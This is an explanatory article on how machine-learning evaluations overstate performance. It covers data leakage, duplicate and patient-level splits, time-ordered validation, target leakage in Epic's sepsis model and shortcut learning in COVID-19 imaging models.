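# Validation failures in machine learning: errors that make models look better than they are

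## What a test score estimates and how it can be too high

In machine learning, validation means estimating how well a model will do on new cases. Developers usually hold back some data, run the finished model on it and report the result as a score. A validation failure is a mistake in this process that makes the score wrong, most often too high. The mistake does not crash the program or make the score look unusual, so people rely on the score when they publish, buy or use the model.

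A machine learning model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. To fit, or train, the model, an algorithm sets those numbers from examples with known outcomes, such as chest X-rays with their diagnoses or old loans with their repayment records. Language models are trained the same way on a far larger scale, with text as the examples.

### Scoring a model on unseen data

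A model's score on the examples used to build it is a poor measure of how well it will predict new cases. *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, points out that a model that merely stored every answer would score perfectly on those examples but predict nothing useful about new ones. The guide calls this overfitting. The model has learned quirks of the particular examples, either instead of a more general pattern or in addition to one.

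Careful developers therefore divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model to the training set. Most models also have settings that someone must choose, such as the number of trees in a random forest, and developers compare the alternatives on the validation set. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model performs. They need a separate test set because if they try twenty settings and keep the one with the best validation score, part of that score is luck. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises researchers to set the test data aside at the start of a project and use it once, on a single model.

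Dividing data three ways leaves less of it for fitting, and the result can depend on which cases land in which set. Cross-validation eases both problems. The developer splits the data into parts called folds, often five or ten, fits a model to all but one, and scores it on the fold left out. This is repeated until each fold has been left out once, and the scores are averaged. In the scikit-learn guide's example, a model sorts 150 iris flowers by species, and the five scores are 0.96, 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00, for an average of 0.98. Each flower is used for testing once, on a model that was not trained on it. The guide still recommends keeping a separate test set for the final evaluation.

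The procedure has produced five models, but the one that goes into use is commonly a sixth, fitted to all the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, found that for linear regression that average estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets drawn from the same population, not the error of this final model. A cross-validation score is therefore best read as an evaluation of the method used to build the model. Their proof assumes ordinary least squares and normally distributed noise of constant size. Under those conditions, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values, while the fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients. Residuals and coefficients are statistically independent in this setting, so the score does not reflect whether an unlucky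 sample has produced a poor model. The theorem covers only this simple case, though earlier researchers had noticed that cross-validation tracks the error of the particular model only weakly.

### Accuracy and AUC

Two scores come up constantly. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is about ranking: Google's *ROC and AUC* defines it as the probability that the model places a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. (The curve in question plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off.)

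Suppose a model gives five patients risk scores for stroke. The two who go on to have a stroke score 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has a stroke with each of the three without makes six pairs. The patient at 0.9 ranks above all three, and the patient at 0.4 ranks above two of them but below the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the model's AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

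Calculating accuracy requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags the patients it scored 0.9 and 0.7 and misses the one it scored 0.4, so it is right for three of the five patients, or 60%. A rule that predicted "no stroke" for everybody would also get 60%. Its AUC would be 0.5, the same as chance, because it ties every pair and each tie counts as half.

### Inflation

Inflation is the reported score minus the score that a correct evaluation of the same procedure would give. Measuring it requires running both evaluations. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) did this for models that use brain scans to predict, among other things, young people's attention problems. Evaluated correctly, the predictions had almost no correlation with the real measurements (0.01). When the team used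 the test participants' data to help choose which brain connections the model would use, the correlation rose to 0.48. Inflation was therefore 0.47, nearly all of the higher score. The error was leakage, which means building or choosing a model with information that would not be available when the model is used.

The words "the same procedure" matter because different procedures can have different true scores. Rosenblatt and colleagues also found that the correlation rose by 0.05 when they skipped a statistical adjustment for background variables. They evaluated both versions properly, so the increase is a difference between two procedures, not inflation.

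Overfitting is different from an inflated test score. Suppose a model gets 99% of its training cases right and 80% of a properly held-out test set. The 19-point gap is overfitting, and the test exposed it. If copies of some training cases had slipped into the test set and the developers had reported 88%, eight points of that score would be inflation, and a reader who saw only the 88% could not detect it.

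A model can do worse after launch than in testing even if the test was sound. A hospital may buy new scanners, or its mix of patients may change, and a model that truly scored 80% can drop to 70%. No test on the old data could have shown this. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends monitoring after launch to catch such drift.

When a model does worse in use than in testing, it can be hard to tell whether conditions changed or the test was bad. The answer depends on what the developers claim. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but failed on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. The score of such a model is valid if its developers claim only that it works where they tested it, but if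 they claim that it works in hospitals generally, the test set was wrong from the start.

Evaluation faults can also lower a score, so any report of a fault has to state its direction. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich, 2019) showed that three common preparation steps can bias the estimate up or down when applied to the whole data set before cross-validation, even if they don't use the outcomes. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that one form of leakage, adjusting for background variables across training and test data together, lowered the correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 in their main data set.

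A larger case involves AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness (the software that presents tasks to a model, runs it and collects its answers), the model scored 95%. Bad grading explains only part of the 53-point difference, because the new harness also changed the procedure. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's results page, credits the harness with a drastic improvement alongside the corrected grades.

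### Why errors that raise a score survive

Faults can raise or lower a score, but they probably do not cancel out over many studies, because people recheck their code after a bad score and stop looking for faults after a good one. Anthropic's engineers have a rule of thumb that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

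neq1's *Error detection bias in research*, a forum post by a pseudonymous researcher, works through the logic with a medical example. An analyst expects some exposure to multiply the risk of a disease by about 1.5, and would not be much surprised by any figure from 0.9 to 2.0. A programming error that throws the estimate outside that range sets off a hunt, and the hunt often succeeds. An error that moves it around within the range gets a casual check. So does an error that takes a truly surprising result and turns it into an ordinary one. With a model's score the comfortable range is lopsided, since higher is what everyone was hoping for. Only a sense of how predictable the outcome really is would make a very high score look suspicious, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that researchers often lack one, having seen what models can do in easier areas such as image recognition.

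Suppose a field's code contains ten faults that raise scores and ten that lower them. Researchers look harder for faults when a score disappoints them, so they find eight of the faults that lower scores but only two of those that raise them. Eight of the ten remaining faults then raise scores, even though the faults were evenly split at first and nobody cheated.

The evidence that scientists do check this way comes mostly from outside machine learning. In *Fooling Ourselves*, Nuzzo (2015) describes how the statistician Andrew Gelman had to disown the crucial section of a paper five years after publication because he had got the sign of one variable wrong. An undergraduate found the mistake while trying to replicate the work. Gelman said he had missed it because "the results seemed perfectly reasonable". Nuzzo also describes a study that followed three molecular-biology laboratories through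 165 experiments. In 88% of the cases where a result went against expectation, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment, while results that agreed with expectation got little or no scrutiny. In a separate check of more than 250 psychology papers, over a tenth of the p-values were wrong, and where the error was big enough to change whether a result counted as significant, it favoured the researchers' expectations more than 90% of the time. That last figure fits uneven checking well, but it would also fit researchers making more errors in their own favour to begin with.

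One commenter on neq1's post, who worked on language processing, thought that field fairly safe because a bug is unlikely to raise accuracy on held-out data. That is true of bugs inside the model, which nearly always lower accuracy, but not of bugs that let held-out data into the training. The one close look at machine-learning papers that bears on the question is also evidence against the commenter's view. Kapoor and Narayanan rechecked twelve studies predicting civil war, and the four with errors were exactly the four that had claimed an advantage for complex models.

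### How common leakage is

Most of what we know about the extent of the problem comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton. They gathered reviews in which researchers had already examined machine-learning papers in their own field, and added up the papers those researchers had found at fault. All of the reviews included papers with leakage.

The total has changed over time. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reported 329 papers in 17 fields, drawn from 20 reviews. The journal version a year later drew on 22 reviews but reported 294 papers, also in 17 fields. The total probably fell because of a correction. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review, while the pair's later list counts 16 and 22. That removes 54 papers, more than the whole drop of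 35. Their online list, a Princeton University page with the same title, was last updated in May 2024 and has 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. Its rows add up to that total, and a single law review supplies 156 of the papers, almost a quarter.

These totals don't show what share of all machine-learning papers is affected. Twenty-one of the 41 reviews don't report how many papers they examined. The other twenty covered 1,014 papers and found faults in 560, or 55%, but they aren't a representative sample. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that documented failures, which excludes fields whose reviewers found nothing wrong, and reviewers tend to start where they already suspect trouble. The rates also vary widely, from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to 17 of 17 in satellite imaging. Leaving out just the review of law papers lowers the overall rate to 48%.

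Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, since most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. It is sound as a lower bound on a count, but it does not measure how much each paper's results were inflated. They add that a failure of this kind does not make a claim false. The claim may hold in narrower circumstances, or it may lack the evidence its authors thought they had.

### Eight types of leakage

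Kapoor and Narayanan used the reviews to draw up a classification with eight types in three groups. They also propose a reporting checklist based on it.

| Group | Type | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | The score comes from the training data |
| | Joint preparation | Developers multiply rare cases to balance the data, then split it, and copies land on both sides |
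| | Joint selection of inputs | Developers keep the inputs that predict well across all cases, test cases included |
| | Duplicates | The same record sits in both sets |
| Inputs the model should not have | Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Test data unlike the cases the claim is about | Temporal leakage | The training data include records from after the test cases |
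| | Dependence between cases | Tissue images from one patient fall in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | Developers leave borderline cases of autism out of the test |

Illegitimate inputs have no subtypes because judging whether an input is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject. For example, whether a drug record counts as fair evidence depends on what a doctor would know at the moment of prediction. Unlike the other types, sampling bias passes no information from the test set to the model, and earlier writers did not count it as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces misleading associations between inputs and outcome and leads to scores that are too high.

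The classification has no separate entry for trying many models on the test set and reporting the best one, or for a faulty answer key or grader. The survey includes unsuitable metrics, but as a different kind of problem. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a language model's training data, would presumably go under duplicates, though the training text is too large to check by simply comparing two lists of records.

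## Splitting the data to match how the model will be used

A test score is a good guide to future performance only if the test cases differ from the training cases in the same ways that future cases will. Suppose several hospitals pool their scans to build a model that detects a tumour. The developers could plan to use the model in any of four ways, and each requires a different split of the data.

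| Intended use | What to hold out for testing |
|---|---|
| New scans of patients already in the data | Each patient's latest scans |
| New patients at the same hospitals | All the scans of some patients |
| Patients at other hospitals | All the data from some hospitals |
| Next year's patients | Everything after a certain date |

These can combine. A model for next year's new patients needs a test set with both later dates and different people.

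Most people first try splitting the rows at random. This suits data whose rows are unrelated, such as one scan each from unrelated patients in a period when nothing changed. Real data often contain duplicates, repeat visits, long series of measurements or records from neighbouring places, and a random split puts these related rows in both the training and test sets.

### Copies on both sides

If a row appears twice in the data and a random 80% of rows go into training, a copy that lands in the test set has its duplicate in the training set about 80% of the time. With three copies, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is about 96%. A model that has only memorised its training rows gets a test row right whenever a copy of it was in training.

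Near duplicates have the same effect and are harder to find. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of 7,200 brain MRI images and found that 1,269 of its 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set, although the curator had announced that the latest version contained no duplicates and no overlap between training and test images. The collection merges older ones, and 1,755 images from one of these appear two to five times each, typically once mirrored and once not.

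In biology, proteins of the same family can be near copies because their sequences are similar. *Refnd* (2026) tested models that predict how strongly a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, acts against microbes. In one random split, 1,494 test peptides closely resembled training peptides and 231 did not. When the researchers kept similar sequences on the same side of the split, the correlation between predictions and measurements dropped to about 0.51, and a neural network no longer outperformed a simple linear model.

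### Several records from one person

Suppose 100 patients have 10 scans each, and a developer picks 200 of the 1,000 scans at random for testing. About 89 patients will have at least one scan in the test set, since the chance that a given patient has none is about 0.8^10, or 11%. A test patient would be missing from the training set only if all ten of their scans were picked for testing, and fewer than one split in 100,000 does this to even one patient. In practice, every test patient also has scans in the training set, and the average test scan has about seven other scans of the same person there.

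A split by patient puts 80 patients in the training set and 20 in the test set. The sets are the same sizes as before, 800 and 200 scans, but no patient appears in both.

How much this matters depends on how recognisable people are from their scans. In the worst case, half the patients have the disease, the scans contain no trace of it, and two scans of the same person always look more alike than scans of two different people. A model that finds the most similar training scan and copies its diagnosis will then be right on almost all 200 test scans under the random split, but only about half the time under the split by patient, which is no better than chance.

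A drawback of splitting by patient is that the score comes from only 20 people and can vary a good deal depending on which 20 they are. Cross-validation with 20 whole patients in each fold reduces this variation because it tests on all 100.

The number of people in a dataset is sometimes enough to show that it was split wrongly. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) criticised a 2021 system that lets drones read rescue gestures. The system's developers had filmed six people, put a random 10% of the data in the test set and reported accuracy above 99%. Holding out even one person would have taken about 17% of the data, so the test set must have included people the model had trained on, whereas a rescue drone will mostly see people it has not trained on. Varga did not rerun the system on unseen people, so how far its accuracy would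 fall is unknown.

### The same models under both splits

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, kept the data and the type of model fixed and changed only how they grouped the data when splitting it. Their first data set had 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. A model that distinguished patients from healthy people had an AUC of 0.892 when they split by recording and 0.693 when they split by person. The size of the drop is uncertain because only eight of the people were healthy, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.33.

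Their second data set had 5,875 recordings from 42 patients, and the task was to predict how severe each patient's symptoms were. The model's R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains, fell from 0.105 to −0.037. An R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, so the model was of no use for a new patient. Its predictions depended mostly on age. Since age differs between people but not between one person's recordings, Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the apparent skill came largely from learning who each patient was.

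The drop can be much smaller. A leukaemia benchmark, *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), reports an AUC of 0.920 for a split by image and 0.880 for a split by patient. Hou, He and colleagues (2026), in *MalariaNet*, used 27,558 pictures of single blood cells from about 200 microscope slides. Cells from one slide share its stain and lighting. Accuracy was 97.06% when they split by cell and 95.61% when they split by slide. That difference is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but accuracy was lower with the split by slide for all eight models they tried.

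The leak did more damage to their comparisons between designs. One variant had seemed seven points better on images from another site. After they retrained with whole slides kept together, its lead was 1.8 points, well within the noise.

Duong and colleagues have good evidence that a grouped split lowers scores because it keeps related images from appearing in both the training and test sets, not because it is harder for some other reason. They first grouped the brain images with a search that missed mirrored copies, then regrouped them by patient and by every copy they could find. The same models, trained on fixed image features, scored 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points lower after the regrouping. Nearly all of the loss was on images that had previously had a copy, or another image of the same patient, in the training set. Scores on the 750 images without such a link changed by only 0.4 points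 on average.

Papers often do not make clear which split they used. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of dental X-ray models, found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed a split by patient.

### Time order

When data is collected over time, the order of the training and test sets also matters. Ghani, Walsh and Wang point out in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* that when cross-validation shuffles such data, the training set probably contains records from the future and the test set records from the past. A model trained on 2018 and 2020 and tested on 2019 only has to interpolate between years it has seen, while a model in use has to make predictions for a period after its training data ends. The relevant date is when a record became available, because an event may take a week or a year to reach the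 database.

Frequent measurements also create near duplicates. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from 3.88 million records, taken once a second. A ship's state hardly changes from one second to the next, so under a random split almost every test record had near duplicates in the training data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached an R² of 0.99 on the random split but −0.36 when trained on the first 80% of the period and tested on the last 20%. Ten different random splits gave almost identical results, so repeating a random split does not reveal the problem.

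The near copies do not explain the whole drop. The ship's draft (how deep it sits in the water) never changed during the last stretch, and decision trees cannot predict values beyond the range they were trained on. A linear model did slightly better on the chronological split, at 0.84 against 0.80. The comparison does not separate the effect of the near copies from the effect of the new conditions.

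A single cut also tests the model on only one stretch of time, which may be unusual. Walk-forward testing repeats the cut at successive dates. With a year of data, a developer trains on January to June and tests on July, then trains on January to July and tests on August, and so on to December. The developer then averages the six scores. Some developers drop the oldest month at each step, which keeps the training set the same size and helps if old data no longer resemble current data.

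*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) describes a trade-off between respecting time order, having enough training data and testing on the whole record. In the example, walk-forward testing never tests on January to June and trains on an average of 8.5 months of data. Cross-validation with one month per fold tests on every month and trains on 11 months each time. Models generally do better with more training data, so the walk-forward score can be lower even if time order makes no difference.

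To isolate the effect of time order, a developer needs a random split with the same training sizes. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes making one by shuffling the rows and then reusing the walk-forward folds on the shuffled data. In the example above, the developer would train on half of the shuffled rows and test on the next twelfth, then move forward a twelfth at a time. The effect of time order is the shuffled score minus the ordered score. In a check on 92 sets of currency prices, where past prices should help very little, the difference was only −0.006 in AUC. On 14 data sets with real dates, it averaged 0.023.

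Many forecasting models take a window of recent values as input, such as the last seven days, so windows that start a day apart share six of their seven days. If a developer cuts the series into windows before splitting it, values from the test windows also appear in the training data. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), this mistake lowered the measured error from 2.09 to 1.68 in the worst case. Developers can avoid it by splitting the series first and then cutting windows within each part, leaving a gap between the parts if neighbouring values are nearly identical. Leakage is harder to avoid when language models forecast past events, because their training text may include the outcomes.

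### Nearby places

Two forest plots 50 metres apart share soil and weather, and perhaps a satellite pixel. A model that estimates timber from satellite images can therefore do well on one plot by memorising the other. Kapoor and Narayanan point to block cross-validation as a way to handle dependent data. For spatial data, the developer divides the area into a grid and assigns all the plots in a square to the same fold. The squares should be wider than the distance over which plots resemble each other.

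Splitting the data into spatial blocks does not fix what Kapoor and Narayanan call spatial bias, which is testing in one region and making claims about others. A model tested on held-out squares in Bavaria may still fail in Spain. It is also less clear how much leakage through location usually raises a score than how much leakage through people or dates does. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* covers 2,047 data sets but leaves spatial data largely untested.

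### Splits that are too hard

A stricter split is not always more correct. Kapoor and Narayanan object to test cases that depend on the training data, but make an exception when the claim is about data with the same dependence. If the Parkinson's recordings came from a service that would keep monitoring the same 42 patients, the model could legitimately use what it had learned about each of them, and a split by person would understate how well it would perform. A fair test would train on each patient's earlier recordings and test on later ones. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones fly, similarly criticises random splits only when the goal is to predict a new flight, and accepts that they may sometimes suit filling gaps within a record.

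*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) shows how much the choice of split can change a score. The task was to rank lines of code by how soon programmers would remove them. The score was concordance, which, like AUC, is the share of pairs ranked in the right order. With the same model and lines, concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the data by file, about 0.75 when they split it by directory or by commit (the batch of changes that added a line), and 0.72 when they tested forward in time. Splitting by repository, or whole project, gave the lowest score.

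The researchers reject the 0.83 because lines from the same commit tend to have the same outcome, and splitting by file puts such lines in both the training and test sets. They set aside the repository score because it measures how the model does on projects it has never seen, but they recommend such tools for projects with a known history. A company selling the tool to new customers would want the repository score. The forward test needs repeating with different cut-off dates, since its result ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five of them.

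A test can also become too hard by accident. Duong and colleagues scored models on the official brain-image test set after removing every image linked to training. Only 87 of the 1,600 images remained, and 74 of them showed gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from a source that had supplied none of the training gliomas. Models got 30% to 37% of the 87 right. When the team pooled all the images and made a new split by patient, similar models scored about 94%, so the low scores mostly reflect the change of source.

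Short test periods can also make modest errors look severe. In the ship study, one scheme divided the record into three blocks, then trained and tested within each. Even a physics formula with three coefficients scored an R² of −2.78, because R² compares a model's errors with the variation in the test data, and fuel use varied little within each short test period.

### Finding copies and groups before splitting

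The procedure that Duong and colleagues used for images is unusually thorough, and most of it carries over to other data.

1. List whatever could tie rows together, such as a person, slide, recording, machine or site. The key may be in a file name: Datta and Miranda Soberanis took each speaker's identity from the recording's name, and the malaria images carry their slide's identifier in theirs. If a collection merges older ones, the originals may still have the identifiers. Duong and colleagues recovered patient identities for 4,846 tumour images this way.
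2. Find exact copies by computing a checksum, a short code that comes out the same for identical content. For images, use the decoded pixels, because one picture saved twice can produce two different files. For tables, leave out row numbers and other columns that are unique to each row.
3. Find near copies. Duong and colleagues gave each image a perceptual hash, a 64-bit code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. They kept pairs whose codes differed in at most 8 bits, then required a correlation of at least 0.95 between small versions of the two images. Repeat the search with the images rotated and mirrored. Their first search skipped this and linked 757 test images to training, against 1,269 in the second.
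4. Look at a sample of pairs on both sides of the threshold. All 130 accepted pairs that the team inspected came from the same image or the same examination. So did most of the 40 rejected pairs, which means the search still missed some.
5. Merge the links into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together, along with everything else from the same patient and any artificially altered copies. Inspect the largest groups, because one false match can chain unrelated cases together.
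6. Assign whole groups to training or test, and confirm that none is on both sides. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a tutorial, advises grouping the inner splits used for tuning as well.

The scikit-learn library has functions for the last step, but GroupKFold is easy to misuse. It assigns groups to folds by size, so shuffling the rows and running it again does not produce a new split. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the rows ten times and got the same folds every time. When they used StratifiedGroupKFold with shuffling turned on, they got ten different splits.

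Sometimes a dataset lacks the identifiers needed to group its records. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, used MRI slices without patient identifiers. The researchers compared every test slice with every training slice and found that 874 of 960 (91%) had a match with a similarity of at least 0.99. All 960 had a match at a threshold of 0.95, but scans of different people's heads also look alike, so a match at that level is weak evidence that two slices came from the same patient. Because the researchers couldn't group the slices by patient, they treated their score as an upper bound and made no claim about new patients.

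## Finding inputs that give away the answer

Target leakage is leakage through an input that records or follows from the outcome the model is meant to predict. A correct split does not reveal it, because the test rows have the same column as the training rows and the model scores well on both. The problem appears only when someone uses the model on new cases, for which that column is still empty.

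Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, count information about the target as leakage when a model cannot legitimately use it. For most inputs, this use is legitimate only if the person using the model would already have the input's value at the time of prediction.

Developers have to know when a model will make its prediction before they can judge whether an input is fair. A biopsy result is a fair input for a model that predicts whether a treated cancer will return, but not for one used to decide who needs a biopsy.

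### How a column breaks the rule

The simplest examples are fields that someone fills in after the outcome. In one model meant to detect prostate cancer, a highly predictive input was a column called PROSSURG, which recorded whether the patient had had prostate surgery. The mistake is obvious to anyone who looks at that column, but a large data set can have thousands of columns with cryptic names. Ghani and colleagues note that a perfect stand-in for the outcome is often easy to catch because it produces a perfect score. An approximate stand-in raises the score less and is harder to notice.

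Overwritten records are harder to spot because the column looks legitimate. Suppose a lender trains a model on loan applications from 2021 and takes each applicant's credit limit from its customer table. The lender knew every limit in 2021, but the table stores only the current figure, and the lender cuts the limit of anyone who defaults. For a customer who defaulted in 2023, the "2021" input is a consequence of the default. The lender needs a dated history of the limits or a copy of the table from 2021.

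Identifiers can reveal the outcome too. If a research team enrols cancer patients in spring and healthy volunteers in summer, and numbers people as they arrive, the low numbers all belong to cancer patients. File dates and row order can also reveal the outcome. Guts (2018), in *Target Leakage in Machine Learning*, warns that people can sometimes recover the outcome from such clues or from outside data sets, and cites a prediction competition as an example.

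Sometimes the choice of rows gives away the answer. Ghani and colleagues give the example of a training set that includes people because they received a social service in the following three months. No column records the service, but whether a person appears in the data depends on whether they later received it.

In medicine, inputs often record what a doctor already suspects. A prescription, a test order or a transfer to intensive care may come before the official diagnosis but happen because someone has recognised the disease.

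### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small. Its inputs included antibiotics, and it scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from three healthcare organisations. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022).

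In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on adults admitted to their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the number of alerts and missed cases, but it cannot explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

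Part of the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's AUC and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis, so the gap is not a measurement of leakage. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested directly whether the model depended on doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis, and looked for four signs that staff had begun to act: orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. At least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. The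 median lead for antibiotics was 55 minutes.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:20 the model receives the order and its score crosses the alert threshold. At 2:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary evaluation counts this as a correct warning given 35 minutes early, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

Kamran and colleagues evaluated the same model three times, using an earlier cut-off each time. They scored each stay by its highest prediction before the cut-off and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

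| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With all signs of treatment excluded, the model ranked patients no better than chance. A separate check that excluded only predictions made after a blood culture order gave an AUC of 0.53. Some news reports gave this as the final result and wrote it as 53%, but an AUC is not a percentage of patients.

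The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is only partly due to reliance on doctors' orders, because earlier predictions also have less data to draw on. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when treatment began and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the fall in Epic's AUC might have happened without any use of orders.

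The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of those without it stayed for more than 86 hours, and a longer stay gives more chances for at least one high score.

The moment of prediction determines whether the orders break the availability rule. An antibiotic order is already in the record when the model runs at 2:20, so it would pass a timestamp check. But an early warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when the order does not yet exist. The same order would be a fair input for a model that forecasts how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need tomorrow.

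### What Epic changed

After the 2024 study, Epic pointed to hospitals that had reported benefits from the same model. *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the company's figures of 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Such results depend on the hospital's staff and routines as well as the alerts, so they can be right even if the model ranks patients poorly before treatment. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model.

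By then Epic had revised the model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents in which Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. Epic was also adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relying less on antibiotic orders. The second version, released in 2022, is a different kind of model, built from many decision trees.

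The updated version of Epic's sepsis model does much better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the first version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

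Staff could see the alerts during that test, which is one of its weaknesses. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help make its own prediction correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version was introduced.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. In 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the new version had an AUC of 0.89 by the same definition. Counting only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but counting only those made before the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. That second restriction also raised a measure of precision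 from 0.24 to 0.38, so it probably changed the mix of patients. Reliance on doctors' suspicions may therefore account for only part of the drop in AUC. The model's inputs still include medications given to the patient.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a real signal that separates the classes in the collected data but has nothing to do with what the model is supposed to detect. In 2020 researchers built thousands of systems to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, but a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcut learning as one major reason, with the patient's position and text on the image as typical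 shortcuts.

Suppose all the COVID-19 X-rays in a data set come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B. Hospital A's technicians put a small "R" in the corner of each image, and hospital B's put an arrow. A model can then classify every image correctly using only these marks.

None of the checks on the split will reveal that the letter gives away the answer. No image appears twice, no patient is in both the training and test sets, and the dates can be in order. The letter also passes the availability rule, since it is on the image when the model makes its prediction. Holding out a whole hospital would normally help, but here each hospital has only one class, so it has no pairs of positive and negative cases from which to compute an AUC.

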